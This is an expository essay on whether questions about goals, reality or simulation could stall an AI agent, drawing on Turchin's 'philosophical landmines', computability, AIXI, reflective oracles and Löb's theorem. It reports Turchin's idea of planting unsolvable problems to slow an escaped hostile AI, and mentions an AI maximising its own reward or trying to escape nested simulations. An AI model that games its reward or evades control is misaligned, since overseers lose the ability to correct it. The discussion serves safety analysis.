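# Can questions about its goals, its world-model or whether it is simulated stall an artificial agent?

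## The claim and the three questions behind it

An artificial agent is a computer program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to serve a goal. An agent that runs a warehouse, for example, orders stock, directs robots and tries to keep the shelves full at the lowest cost. Nearly everything it has to work out concerns lorries, shelves and prices. But if it can reason about any subject, it can also reason about itself, and it might stop ordering stock to ask why it should pursue its goal, whether its model of the world describes anything real, or whether it is running inside a simulation.

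Some writers on AI risk have argued that such questions could stall a very capable agent, which might freeze, loop forever or become erratic. Their argument uses a few terms. An agent's world-model is its internal description of how its world behaves, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. Its ontology is the set of things and states it uses to describe that world, which for the warehouse agent are crates, shelves, orders and money. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. A terminal goal is something the agent pursues for its own sake. If the warehouse agent fills shelves only to earn money, and wants money for its own sake, then money is its terminal goal and the question "what for?" has no further answer.

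### The claim in its published form

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, gave the claim its fullest published form. They sort several dozen routes to catastrophe by how powerful the AI has become, and place halting at the last stage, when a single AI already runs the world. If that AI halts, whatever it controls may stop too, including infrastructure, brain implants and the defences against other AIs, while its military drones might keep operating without supervision. It could halt because of a bug, because it has finished its task, or because it encounters what Turchin calls a philosophical landmine, an idea or problem that might make an AI halt, loop or become dangerous. Turchin and Denkenberger consider late-stage halting unlikely.

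Their leading example is an agent that tries to prove its goal from observed facts, finds that no facts can prove a goal, concludes that the goal is arbitrary and halts. They think this is especially likely in a design that can modify its own goals, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and had more time to think.

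A year earlier, Alexey Turchin's *Message to any future AI* (2017) had given a longer list, with sixteen landmines in its sixth section. Neither text sorts its items by question, but most fall under one of the three.

| Question | Turchin and Denkenberger | Turchin |
|---|---|---|
| Why pursue this goal? | No observed fact proves a goal; a friendly AI's goals may contradict one another; the universe will end, or its total value is infinite and no act can change it | The total value of everything that exists cannot change; a terminal goal serves no further goal; the AI may as well set its own reward to the maximum; a strong enough AI reaches any goal quickly and then stops; some piece of code might push its utility to infinity |
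| Does my world-model describe anything real? | The AI cannot prove important facts about its own future versions; it may doubt that it exists | Does the AI exist, or is it only a possible AI? Why does anything exist? What are qualia, the felt qualities of experience? Can mathematics have a consistent basis? Are there aliens, and what do they want? Is the AI's own end statistically near (the "doomsday argument")? Does some copy of every observer survive in a branching universe? |
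| Am I in a simulation? | The AI probably lives in a simulation nested inside others | How many levels are there, and what do their owners want? |

Three of the sixteen items don't fit any category. One is a catch-all for other unsolved problems, one asks the AI which thought would stop it at once, and the last is the number 42, the joke answer to everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

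The claim covers other outcomes besides a halt. On Turchin and Denkenberger's account, an AI that believes in nested simulations tries to please as many levels of owners as it can, or to escape. In the *Message*, Turchin discusses simulations mostly under the heading of "Easter eggs", his term for arguments that would leave an AI unsure what is real and so make it behave well in case someone is testing it. Such an AI would change its behaviour but keep acting. An AI that sets its own reward to the maximum has also made a decision, though one that is useless to everyone else. The predictions of a standstill are mostly in the table's first two rows.

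### Where the idea came from and what Turchin wanted it for

The 2018 paper cites Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, for the idea of a landmine. But Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, neither uses the term nor describes an AI that halts. Dai worried that the people building a safe AI would rest its design on many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever, when philosophers have fully solved almost none of their significant problems. In the discussion under the post, Dai feared that the builders would get the answers wrong while thinking they had them right. An AI built on such answers would act confidently on a mistake instead of stalling.

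The phrase "philosophical landmine" has another use on the same forum. In a post that the *LW4EA* series revived, it means a remark, such as "how can you really say what's true?", after which the people in the conversation stop thinking.

The halting idea appears in Turchin's *A Map* (2015), a chart of ways AI could fail, and grew out of his arguments with the blogger who writes hitthelimit, a Russian-language blog. The blogger held that an AI which keeps improving will eventually achieve any goal in finite time and then stop, and that this may be why nobody has seen signs of alien civilisations. Turchin doubted that this fully explained the lack of signs, but he added cases of his own. In one, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible comes to believe that everything possible already exists. If so, the number of paperclips is infinite and fixed, and the AI may halt. He conceded that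 this argument can be refuted and offered it only as an illustration. He also argued that an AI might be worse placed than a person, because pain, instinct and emotion lead people from facts to duties, and an AI with access to its own source code would have nothing equivalent.

None of these texts reports a program that stalled over a question of this kind. The only real program in the 2018 paper's section on halting is Eurisko, an early self-improving system. One of its rules exploited the program's internal measure of usefulness, but this was a flaw in how the program scored its rules and did not involve reflection on whether its goals had a basis.

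In the *Message*, Turchin also saw landmines as a weapon. People would leave unsolvable problems where a hostile AI that had escaped control could find them, hoping it would stop or slow down while trying to solve them. He asks benevolent AIs to skip the section. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) keeps the same sixteen items and ranks messages of every kind as the last line of defence, after preventing or slowing the creation of AI, aligning it, catching it when it turns on its makers, and confining it. Turchin gives such messages a small chance of success and a low cost. He also warns that an AI might go too far in thinking about nested simulations and change its behaviour in completely unpredictable ways.

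In proto.life's 2021 article *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler objected that an AI would presumably want to keep growing whatever the arguments. This is a fair reply to the idea that an AI might be talked into giving up, but a weaker reply to the idea that it might get stuck, because a program can be caught in a loop without wanting to be. A more damaging point is that Turchin's own instructions let the hostile AI either solve the problems or explore why it has decided to ignore them, so an agent with work to do can choose the second option.

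### What the halting theorem rules out

Turchin and Denkenberger introduce their section with a misstatement of the halting problem. They say that nobody can predict, before running an algorithm, when it will stop. They conclude that because any AI is a program, nobody, including the AI, can predict whether or when it will halt.

The theorem, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Alan Turing, is narrower. No single procedure decides correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. If such a procedure H existed, we could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program P and runs H to check whether P would stop when given its own text as input. D would then run forever if H outputs "it stops", and stop if H outputs "it runs forever". When given its own text, D would do the opposite of what H outputs about it. H would therefore be wrong about D,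 so H cannot exist.

Turing's result means that every candidate procedure for deciding whether programs stop fails on some program. It does not mean that any particular program is impossible to understand, let alone that a given agent may stop at any moment. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop. For example, a loop that counts down from ten stops after ten rounds. Turing's result also concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A deterministic machine that receives no outside input and whose whole state fits into *n* bits has at most 2ⁿ different states. If it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same cycle forever. In principle, then, one can always determine whether such a machine will stop, though the number of steps is impractically large for any computer of useful size.

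A designer can also guarantee a stop without predicting anything. A counter that cuts off the agent's deliberation after a million steps is enough, even if the deliberation is hopeless.

The word "halting" adds to the confusion. In Turing's sense, a program halts when it finishes, which is usually what its user wants, so an agent that ponders its goal forever fails to halt. Turchin and Denkenberger use "halting" for both cases, arguing that an infinite loop looks like a halt from outside.

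The counter does not settle the claim, though, because ending a computation does not supply a good action. A chess program that runs out of time plays the best move it has found so far, which is often decent. An agent cut off while considering whether its goal has any point may have no best answer so far, and what it does then depends on what its designers provided for that case. It might continue with its last plan, call a person, or drop a crate in the middle of the aisle. The claim therefore has to be judged by what the agent does after the cutoff.

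### Three failures and a fourth outcome

"Halting" is too coarse a word for that, because an agent can fail to act well in several ways that call for different remedies.

Non-termination means that a computation never returns a result. For example, a dictionary might define one word only by a second word, and the second only by the first. A reader who keeps looking up each definition never learns what either word means.

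Paralysis is reasoning that ends, or is cut off, without singling out an action. For example, a diner reads the whole menu, finds two dishes equally good and has no rule for breaking ties. The diner has nothing left to think about but still hasn't chosen a dish.

Instability is reasoning whose answer keeps changing. A driver chooses the side road because the motorway will be full, then expects other drivers to think the same and switches to the motorway, then applies the same reasoning to that choice. Unlike the dictionary reader, this driver has an answer at every moment. A deadline forces a choice, but the choice depends on when the deadline falls.

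All three differ from a confident wrong answer. A driver who is sure that a closed bridge is open isn't stuck in a loop or undecided, and will drive to the barrier without delay. Dai feared this kind of error, and a time limit doesn't protect against it.

Another LessWrong post, *AI Alignment Concepts*, similarly divides these problems into philosophical "breakers", which damage an agent, "stoppers", which get it stuck, and "distorters", which make it adopt a random or changed answer. The stoppers include both the dictionary reader and the diner. The distorters are a mixed group, since an agent that swaps its goal once and then steadily pursues the new one is stable but confidently wrong. A commenter doubted that such problems would trip up real systems, because engineers solve them piecemeal while building something useful. Image classifiers, for example, learned to connect the word "dog"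 with dogs without a philosophical account of how symbols get their meaning. This reply is strong where practice corrects mistakes, as it does when a classifier mislabels a photograph. It is weaker for the question of whether the world is a simulation, where practice provides no such correction. The commenter partly concedes this by counting as real landmines only dangerous problems that practical work would not solve.

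### Agents inside the world they reason about

The three questions hardly come up in much of the standard theory of rational choice, because the theory places the agent outside its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to contrast such an agent with one inside its world. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and controls only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy acts in the real world. She is an embedded agent, part of the world she reasons about, so a full model of the world would include her.

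Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent. It has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. These features overlap. For instance, Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts that she can change.

Emmy's size matters most for the question about the world-model. The usual Bayesian method starts from a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy cannot store even one accurate and detailed description of her world, so the true one is not in her collection. Her world-model is therefore not true in detail, and she needs to find out whether it is good enough to act on. Her goal may cause more trouble, since she may discover that she has framed it in an ontology that does not match the real world.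 And because her surroundings can be much larger than she is, they can contain copies of her, which makes it less clear what she is choosing.

These difficulties do not prove that Emmy stalls. Demski and Garrabrant describe what theorists do not yet know how to formalise, and people, who are also embedded agents, mostly manage to act without the theory.

Theorems can establish what an agent of a given design can predict or prove about itself. Formal models of choice and small computed examples show whether a given decision rule settles on an action. Philosophical argument bears on whether doubt about a goal, or about the reality of the world, gives an agent any reason to stop. Experiments on language models and investigations of real incidents are needed to find out whether existing systems do stall.

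## What an agent can predict about itself

An embedded agent has to forecast its own behaviour, because that behaviour is part of the world it is trying to predict. To predict how many crates will be on its shelves on Friday, the warehouse agent must predict how many it will order on Wednesday. Computability theory, the study of what programs can calculate, sets a limit on such forecasts, which can be proved with a very short program.

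### A program that does the opposite of its forecast

Suppose that F is a forecasting program. It takes the text of any program that prints a single digit, 0 or 1, and should return the digit which that program will print. Other programs may run F whenever they like. One of them, the contrarian C, works in three steps:

1. C obtains a copy of its own text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that a programmer can always build this step into a program.
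2. C runs F on that text.
3. C prints 0 if F returns 1, and prints 1 if F returns 0.

If F returns 1, C prints 0, and if F returns 0, C prints 1, so the forecast is wrong either way. Otherwise F never returns anything, so C waits in step 2 forever and there is no forecast. This is true however F works, so no program can return a correct forecast for every program that may consult it.

The proof resembles that of the halting theorem, but the limit is different. If F always returns an answer, then C always finishes, so F fails on a short, simple program that is certain to stop. It fails because C does the opposite of whatever F predicts. Another forecaster, G, can predict C perfectly by running F on C and reversing the result, but G fails on a program that does the opposite of what G predicts.

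What an agent does in such a case depends on how its designer wrote F. If F runs the other program step by step, it never finishes, because running C means running F on C, which means running C again. If F returns "undecided", C has no digit to reverse and does nothing, unless someone wrote a rule for that case. If F keeps correcting its answer to match C's response, it alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If F returns 1 and doesn't revise it, the answer is wrong.

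The theorem also does not show how often an agent meets a contrarian. The warehouse agent has no reason to order forty pallets just because it forecast thirty. A program that prints whatever F returns would make either forecast come true. Contrarians are most likely where somebody gains by being unpredictable, as a penalty taker does in football.

### A world-model that contains the modeller

A forecaster that works by simulation can get stuck even when no agent does the opposite of what it predicts. If a map painted on a town square shows everything in the town, it has to show the square, the map on the square, the square on that map, and so on without end. An agent whose world-model includes the agent itself, along with that world-model, seems to face the same regress.

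Storage is not the main difficulty. By Kleene's result a program can hold its own complete text, and that text is finite. The difficulty is time. Let T be the number of steps the agent needs to reach a decision. Suppose it decides by simulating the world, itself included, up to the moment of that same decision, and then spends c further steps comparing the results. If a simulation takes at least as many steps as the thing it simulates, then

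T ≥ T + c.

No finite T satisfies this when c is greater than zero, so the agent never decides. (Two programs that simulate each other run into the same regress.)

This computation really would never finish, but that happens only if the agent simulates itself exactly, without shortcuts, including the decision it is now making. An agent avoids this problem if it represents itself by a summary, such as "I usually reorder when stock falls below a week's sales", which may be inaccurate but is quick to use. Whether a self-description can be both quick to use and accurate is a harder question, and most of the formal work on it starts from AIXI.

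### AIXI and the worlds missing from its list

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. Nobody can build it, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison. At every turn AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment, in this theory, is a rule ν that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history so far and the action just taken. AIXI starts with a list of environments and gives each the weight

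w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment with a ten-bit description starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description with about a millionth. AIXI predicts with the weighted average of them all, written ξ:

ξ(percept | history, action) = Σ w(ν | history) × ν(percept | history, action).

After each percept, AIXI multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment gave to the percept, then rescales the weights. It then considers all possible future actions and percepts and takes the action with the highest expected reward, discounting later rewards.

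The list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) defines this level of computability and several others as follows.

| Level | What a program can deliver | What a user knows on stopping it early | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | The exact answer, after which it stops | Nothing yet | Whether 91 is prime |
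| Estimable | A value within any margin of error chosen beforehand | The current margin of error | The number π |
| Lower semicomputable | Lower bounds that rise towards the value | The value is at least this high | AIXI's average ξ |
| Limit-computable | Guesses that converge on the value | Nothing about the current error | A version of AIXI that accepts nearly the best action |

AIXI is not one of the programs on its own list, so the list has no world that contains a second AIXI or the physical machinery of the first. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to know which has the higher expected reward, and lower bounds that are still rising do not show which value will end up higher. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that exact AIXI is not even limit-computable.

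The gap matters because AIXI's prediction errors are bounded only if its hypotheses include the true environment, μ. Its total error cannot exceed a constant multiple of log(1/w(μ)), where w(μ) is the weight AIXI initially gives μ. Here, that logarithm is roughly the length of μ's description. If μ is missing, its weight is zero and the bound is infinite. An agent has a "grain of truth" when it gives a probability above zero to the true state of affairs, including itself and other agents. AIXI has no grain of truth in any world that contains agents like it.

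None of this makes AIXI stall, since by definition it takes an action at every turn. But it loses the guarantee that its predictions will improve, so the danger is that it will be confident in a wrong answer.

### Joint AIXI

An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions together with its percepts. Hutter's overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggested treating the actions as random variables drawn from the same universal distribution. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) developed this idea in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* and called the resulting agent joint AIXI. They write that many people had assumed such an agent would fail, but nobody had proved it.

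Joint AIXI keeps one weighted average over hypotheses that generate the whole record of alternating actions and percepts. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the record and predicts the next percept. In AIXI a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts, but in joint AIXI it also gains weight by predicting actions, so the agent's own choices count as evidence about the world. For example, if a hypothesis correctly predicted the warehouse agent's orders, the agent will also trust its predictions about lorries more.

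An adversary who controls the actions can exploit this. Wyeth and Hutter use what may be the simplest environment possible: the agent sends a bit, 0 or 1, and the world returns the same bit as the reward. For some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI assigns to the record of faithful copies falls towards zero as the record grows. This follows from an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. For some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, the universal predictor's probability for the repeated bit falls short of 1 by a fixed margin infinitely often. Each shortfall multiplies the record's probability by a factor below, say, 0.9, so the probability tends to zero. The ordinary AIXI average avoids this problem because the copying world is on its list and only percepts affect the weights.

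The repair is a small change to the arithmetic called normalisation. Some programs in the universal predictor print a finite stretch of output and then nothing more, so its probabilities for the next bit add up to less than one. Normalisation divides each probability by their sum. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to a 1 and 0.1 to a 0, the missing 0.3 is the probability that no bit follows, and normalisation raises the other two to about 0.86 and 0.14. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change the probability of the correct percept approaches one in every deterministic environment on the list, whatever actions an adversary chooses, as long as the percepts keep coming. Together with the negative result, this shows that the original predictor fails because it keeps giving weight to the possibility that no bit will appear, although it does learn that the wrong bit will not. Whether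 the repair works in environments that involve chance is an open question, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

They caution that an adversary picks the actions in the theorem, whereas a working joint AIXI would pick its own and might never produce such a sequence. Nobody knows whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments. The harmful sequence must also be uncomputable. If a deterministic program acts in the copying world, some hypothesis on the list generates the entire record exactly, and the predictor learns it. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect such failures in agents that run on real computers. It also concerns bad predictions, which need not stop an agent from acting.

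### Reflective oracles

The contrarian defeats any forecaster that has to commit itself to a digit. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, therefore considered forecasts about probabilities. An oracle, in computability theory, is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers they may be unable to compute. Theirs takes a machine M, which may flip coins and may consult the same oracle, together with a fraction p between 0 and 1. It returns 1 or 0, sometimes at random. For a machine that is certain to stop and print a digit, the oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions:

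- If M prints 1 with a probability greater than p, then O(M, p) returns 1 with certainty.
- If M prints 1 with a probability less than p, then O(M, p) returns 0 with certainty.

When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either digit, with any odds. Each call is independent of earlier calls. For machines that may run forever, a stronger condition replaces the second one: O returns 0 with certainty if M prints 0 with a probability greater than 1 − p. When neither condition applies, the oracle may again return either digit, with any odds.

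The contrarian now becomes a machine M that calls O(M, ½) and prints the opposite digit. Let r be the probability that M prints 1, and q the probability that the oracle returns 1. Because M reverses the answer, r = 1 − q. There are three cases:

- Suppose r is greater than ½. The oracle must return 1, so q = 1 and r = 0, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose r is less than ½. The oracle must return 0, so q = 0 and r = 1, which is also a contradiction.
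- Suppose r is exactly ½. The oracle is free, and q = ½ gives r = ½, as required.

So the oracle has to return each digit half the time, and M prints each digit half the time. The ½ comes from M's query to the oracle. If M calls O(M, 0.7) instead and reverses the answer, the same reasoning gives r = 0.7 and q = 0.3.

In both cases the answer is a fixed point, a value that stays the same once its own effects are taken into account. A forecaster restricted to 0 and 1 has no fixed point here, because each forecast brings about the other outcome. Allowing every probability in between creates one. To prove that one oracle can do this for all machines at once, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine a table of the oracle's answer probabilities for every question and every machine's probability of printing 1. They define a rule that takes any such table and returns all the tables consistent with it.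 Where a machine's probability equals p exactly, the rule lets the oracle's probability be anything from 0 to 1. They need this range to apply a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that some table is consistent with itself.

The diagonal argument still holds. The oracle gives the correct odds for the contrarian's next digit but does not predict the digit itself. No program can compute a reflective oracle, either. If one could, a contrarian could calculate the oracle's odds without consulting it and then do the opposite with certainty, which would bring back the old contradiction.

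An agent can use the oracle to choose as well as to predict. Suppose action 0 pays $20, with a utility of 0.8, and action 1 pays $15, with a utility of 0.6. The agent sets up a machine E that prints 1 with the probability

(0.6 − 0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.4,

which is the utility of action 1 minus that of action 0, rescaled so that ½ means a tie. It then calls O(E, ½) and takes whichever action the oracle names. As 0.4 is below ½, the oracle must return 0 and the agent takes the $20. If the two actions had equal utility, the oracle would still return one of them, so the agent would never be stuck like the diner with two equally good dishes. Deciding takes a single call and no simulation of anyone.

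The method still works when the world contains other agents of the same kind. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both players show each side half the time. If the second player favoured heads, the first would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails. Favouring tails fails in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to the first player.

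### Finding a grain of truth

Agents that consult a reflective oracle in this way must already know what kind of world and opponents they face. Learning agents lack this knowledge and rely on a list of hypotheses, which may not be able to include agents like themselves. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised this problem in 1993, and Meulemans and colleagues explain why it is circular. Suppose agent 1 has a list of policies that agent 2 might follow, and agent 2's best policy is missing from it. If agent 1 adds that policy, its predictions change and so does its own best policy, which may now be missing from agent 2's list. If agent 2 then adds agent 1's new policy, agent 2's best policy changes too, and agent 1's list is out of date again. The process ends only if the lists are already rich enough to contain the best policies of the agents that use them.

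Small lists of this kind are easy to find. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One such list contains the policies that cooperate until a given round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects an opponent from this list does best with a policy from the same list. This is no longer true if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous move.

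Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein built the first large list in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It contains every environment that a coin-flipping machine with access to one reflective oracle can generate. Some of these machines never finish, which would leave probability unassigned, but the oracle assigns it consistently for every machine that runs another. The weighted average over the list is therefore also on the list, and an agent can choose optimally against that average by consulting the same oracle. This places the agent's own behaviour in the class of things it can predict. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike sets out the same result and concludes that a world may contain other Bayesian agents of equal power while each agent keeps its grain of truth.

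But a grain of truth does not guarantee good choices. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Either could do better by changing its play, but neither does, because each began with a strong belief that any departure from its habit would bring zero reward forever. Neither agent ever tests this belief, so the error persists even if each predicts its own behavior correctly.

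Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. It therefore tries actions that look poor under its beliefs as a whole. If all agents do this, the probability that each is playing close to its best reply approaches one, even if they don't know the game at the start.

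Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, later acknowledged a gap in the solution. Kalai and Lehrer had asked about ordinary Bayesian players in a repeated game with known rules, and the 2016 paper had neither stated nor proved that case fully correctly. Wyeth and colleagues prove that, without any added experimentation, such players eventually behave much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

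They also explain why older impossibility theorems do not apply. One group, by John Nachbar, assumes roughly that for every randomising policy on the list there is also a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising one might take. The new list violates this assumption because it contains a contrarian policy, which at each step *t* queries the oracle about the *t*-th machine and does the opposite. It therefore differs at some step from every deterministic policy on the list.

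Another theorem, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is harder to dismiss in practice. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same value. Adding a tiny random amount to the payoffs makes those values unequal with probability one. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary perturbations. They add that the oracle has enough influence over machines that never finish to make the values exactly equal. Their reply to the theorem is sound, but a physical agent works with noisy estimates and has no such oracle, so it cannot rely on exact ties.

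### Agents that predict their own later actions

AIXI and its oracle version plan all their future moves. People rarely do this. Someone who accepts a job has a rough idea of how they will behave in it and doesn't plan every working day first. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this habit in an agent called Self-AIXI. The agent has one weighted average over environments and another, ζ, over policies it might be following. For each available action, it computes the expected reward of taking that action and then behaving as ζ predicts, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

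This avoids the contrarian's trap because the agent forecasts only its later choices. It makes its present choice by comparing all the available actions. The action it takes goes into the record, ζ learns from it, and the next forecast includes the improvement. Catt and colleagues also tested a simplified version of this agent against a simplified AIXI. Their agent did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

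They prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI under two assumptions. The first is a technical condition on how far its value estimates can be off after actions it would not normally take. The second is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers, which is the grain-of-truth condition again. They leave the search for a suitable class of policies to future work. Wyeth and colleagues supply such a class, consisting of policies that can consult a reflective oracle, but leave the technical condition unproved. At about the same time, Meulemans and colleagues also show that reflective oracles provide a suitable class.

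Self-AIXI still separates its beliefs about itself from its beliefs about the world, but the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues do not. These agents consider whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. A weighted average over these universes, ρ, gives both the probability of the agent's next action (the self-model) and the probability of the next percept after a given action. The agent doesn't use the self-model to choose its actions. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the percept forecasts.

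This raises a difficulty that AIXI does not have. The percept forecast for an action is a fraction:

ρ(percept | history, action) = ρ(history, action, percept) / ρ(history, action).

If the agent is certain that it will not take some action, the denominator is zero and the forecast for that action is undefined. A warehouse agent that was certain to order from supplier A would have no estimate, not even a low one, of what supplier B would deliver, so it could not compare the two. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every possible history has a probability above zero. A designer can easily meet this requirement by including among the agent's hypotheses one universe in which everything happens at random.

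If the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, its predictions of both its percepts and its own actions converge on the truth. Several such agents then predict one another consistently, each taking into account that the others are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues obtain the necessary hypotheses in two ways. One extends the reflective oracle to universes. The other uses a new predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor, and they prove that it exists. In both cases, the apparently endless chain of "I predict that you predict that I predict" resolves to a fixed point.

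### What limit-computability leaves undone

Leike and colleagues also showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which does not follow just from proving that a fixed point exists. Their program lists all possible questions. At stage *k* it has a provisional table of probabilities for the first *k* questions, in steps of 2^(−k). It tests the table by running the machines in those questions for *k* steps and checking that the answers do not violate the oracle's conditions. If the table passes, the program extends it to the next question. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. Each stage has only finitely many tables to try, so the program can return to it only finitely often, and every part of the table eventually settles.

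The program described by Leike and colleagues never reports that a part of its output has settled. A simpler example shows why this is possible. One can guess whether a program stops by running it, guessing "never" at first and switching to "it stops" if it does. This eventually gives the right answer for every program and changes the guess at most once. It does not conflict with the halting theorem, because a user who sees "never" cannot tell from the output whether the guess will change. Leike and colleagues compare their program to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth if the program has run long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

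An agent that used such a program with a deadline would always have an answer to act on. For self-prediction, limit-computability thus removes the threat of an endless regress, but it introduces the risk of an undetected error, because the agent might get different answers at different deadlines and act confidently on one that a longer run would have reversed.

The proof gives no useful bound on that risk, and the search is far too large for practical use. Stage 10 already has more than 10³⁰ possible tables, though the program need not examine them all. Wyeth and Hutter regard the oracle version of AIXI as an excellent approach to embeddedness, but they name one serious limitation. The approach still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Faster code, which is useless to an agent with unlimited computing power, may help a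 real agent a great deal, and the real agent would have to predict how a changed version of itself would think.

Another problem is that every proof about several agents requires them to consult the same reflective oracle. There are many such oracles, and they can differ where more than one answer is consistent. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for separate people, though they suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is reasonable for one agent predicting itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings.

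A bounded agent still has no method of forecasting itself that guarantees a known margin of error by a known time. Logical induction is a computable way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own future probabilities. It removes the need for an oracle, but its guarantees also hold only in the long run.

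## What an agent can prove about itself

Because forecasts can be wrong, a cautious designer might let an agent act only on what it can prove. Before the warehouse agent switched to new ordering software, for example, it would have to prove from accepted axioms that the new software is at least as good as the old. Such an agent would not act on a lucky guess or a persuasive but faulty argument. But it would have to prove some things about itself, and a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits which of these it can prove.

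Much of the research on this restriction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation that the institute's papers so often cite a theorem of pure logic because it illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, which a number can encode, so PA can express statements about its own proofs. The sentence □P means "P has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ P asserts that PA does prove P.

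One might expect PA to prove □P → P, "if P has a proof, then P is true", for every sentence P. Löb's theorem shows that it does so only for sentences it can prove anyway:

If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If PA proves X, it also proves □X, because it can reproduce the check of the proof.
- PA proves that if X → Y and X both have proofs, then so does Y.
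- PA proves □X → □□X, which is the first fact stated inside PA.

It also needs a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can contain its own text. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P", or in symbols L ↔ (□L → P). Now assume that PA proves □P → P.

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then □L → P has one too, because L is equivalent to it.
2. By the third fact, □L also has a proof.
3. By the second fact, P then has a proof. PA can follow these steps, so it proves □L → □P.
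4. Together with the assumption □P → P, this gives □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA has now proved L. By the first fact it also proves □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, PA proves P.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to "PA is consistent". So if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

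The problem extends beyond arithmetic to standard logics of knowledge, which satisfy the same three conditions and add the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true (□P → P for every P). Once such a logic can express sentences like L, it proves everything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this happens to several logics of knowledge and belief on which most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid it. An agent with an inconsistent logic need not stall, but it may quickly choose a bad action because it can find a proof in favour of any action.

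### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, which do the same in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most straightforward formal model, the theorem prevents this.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that has a fallback action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise, so it doesn't need to trust the suggester.

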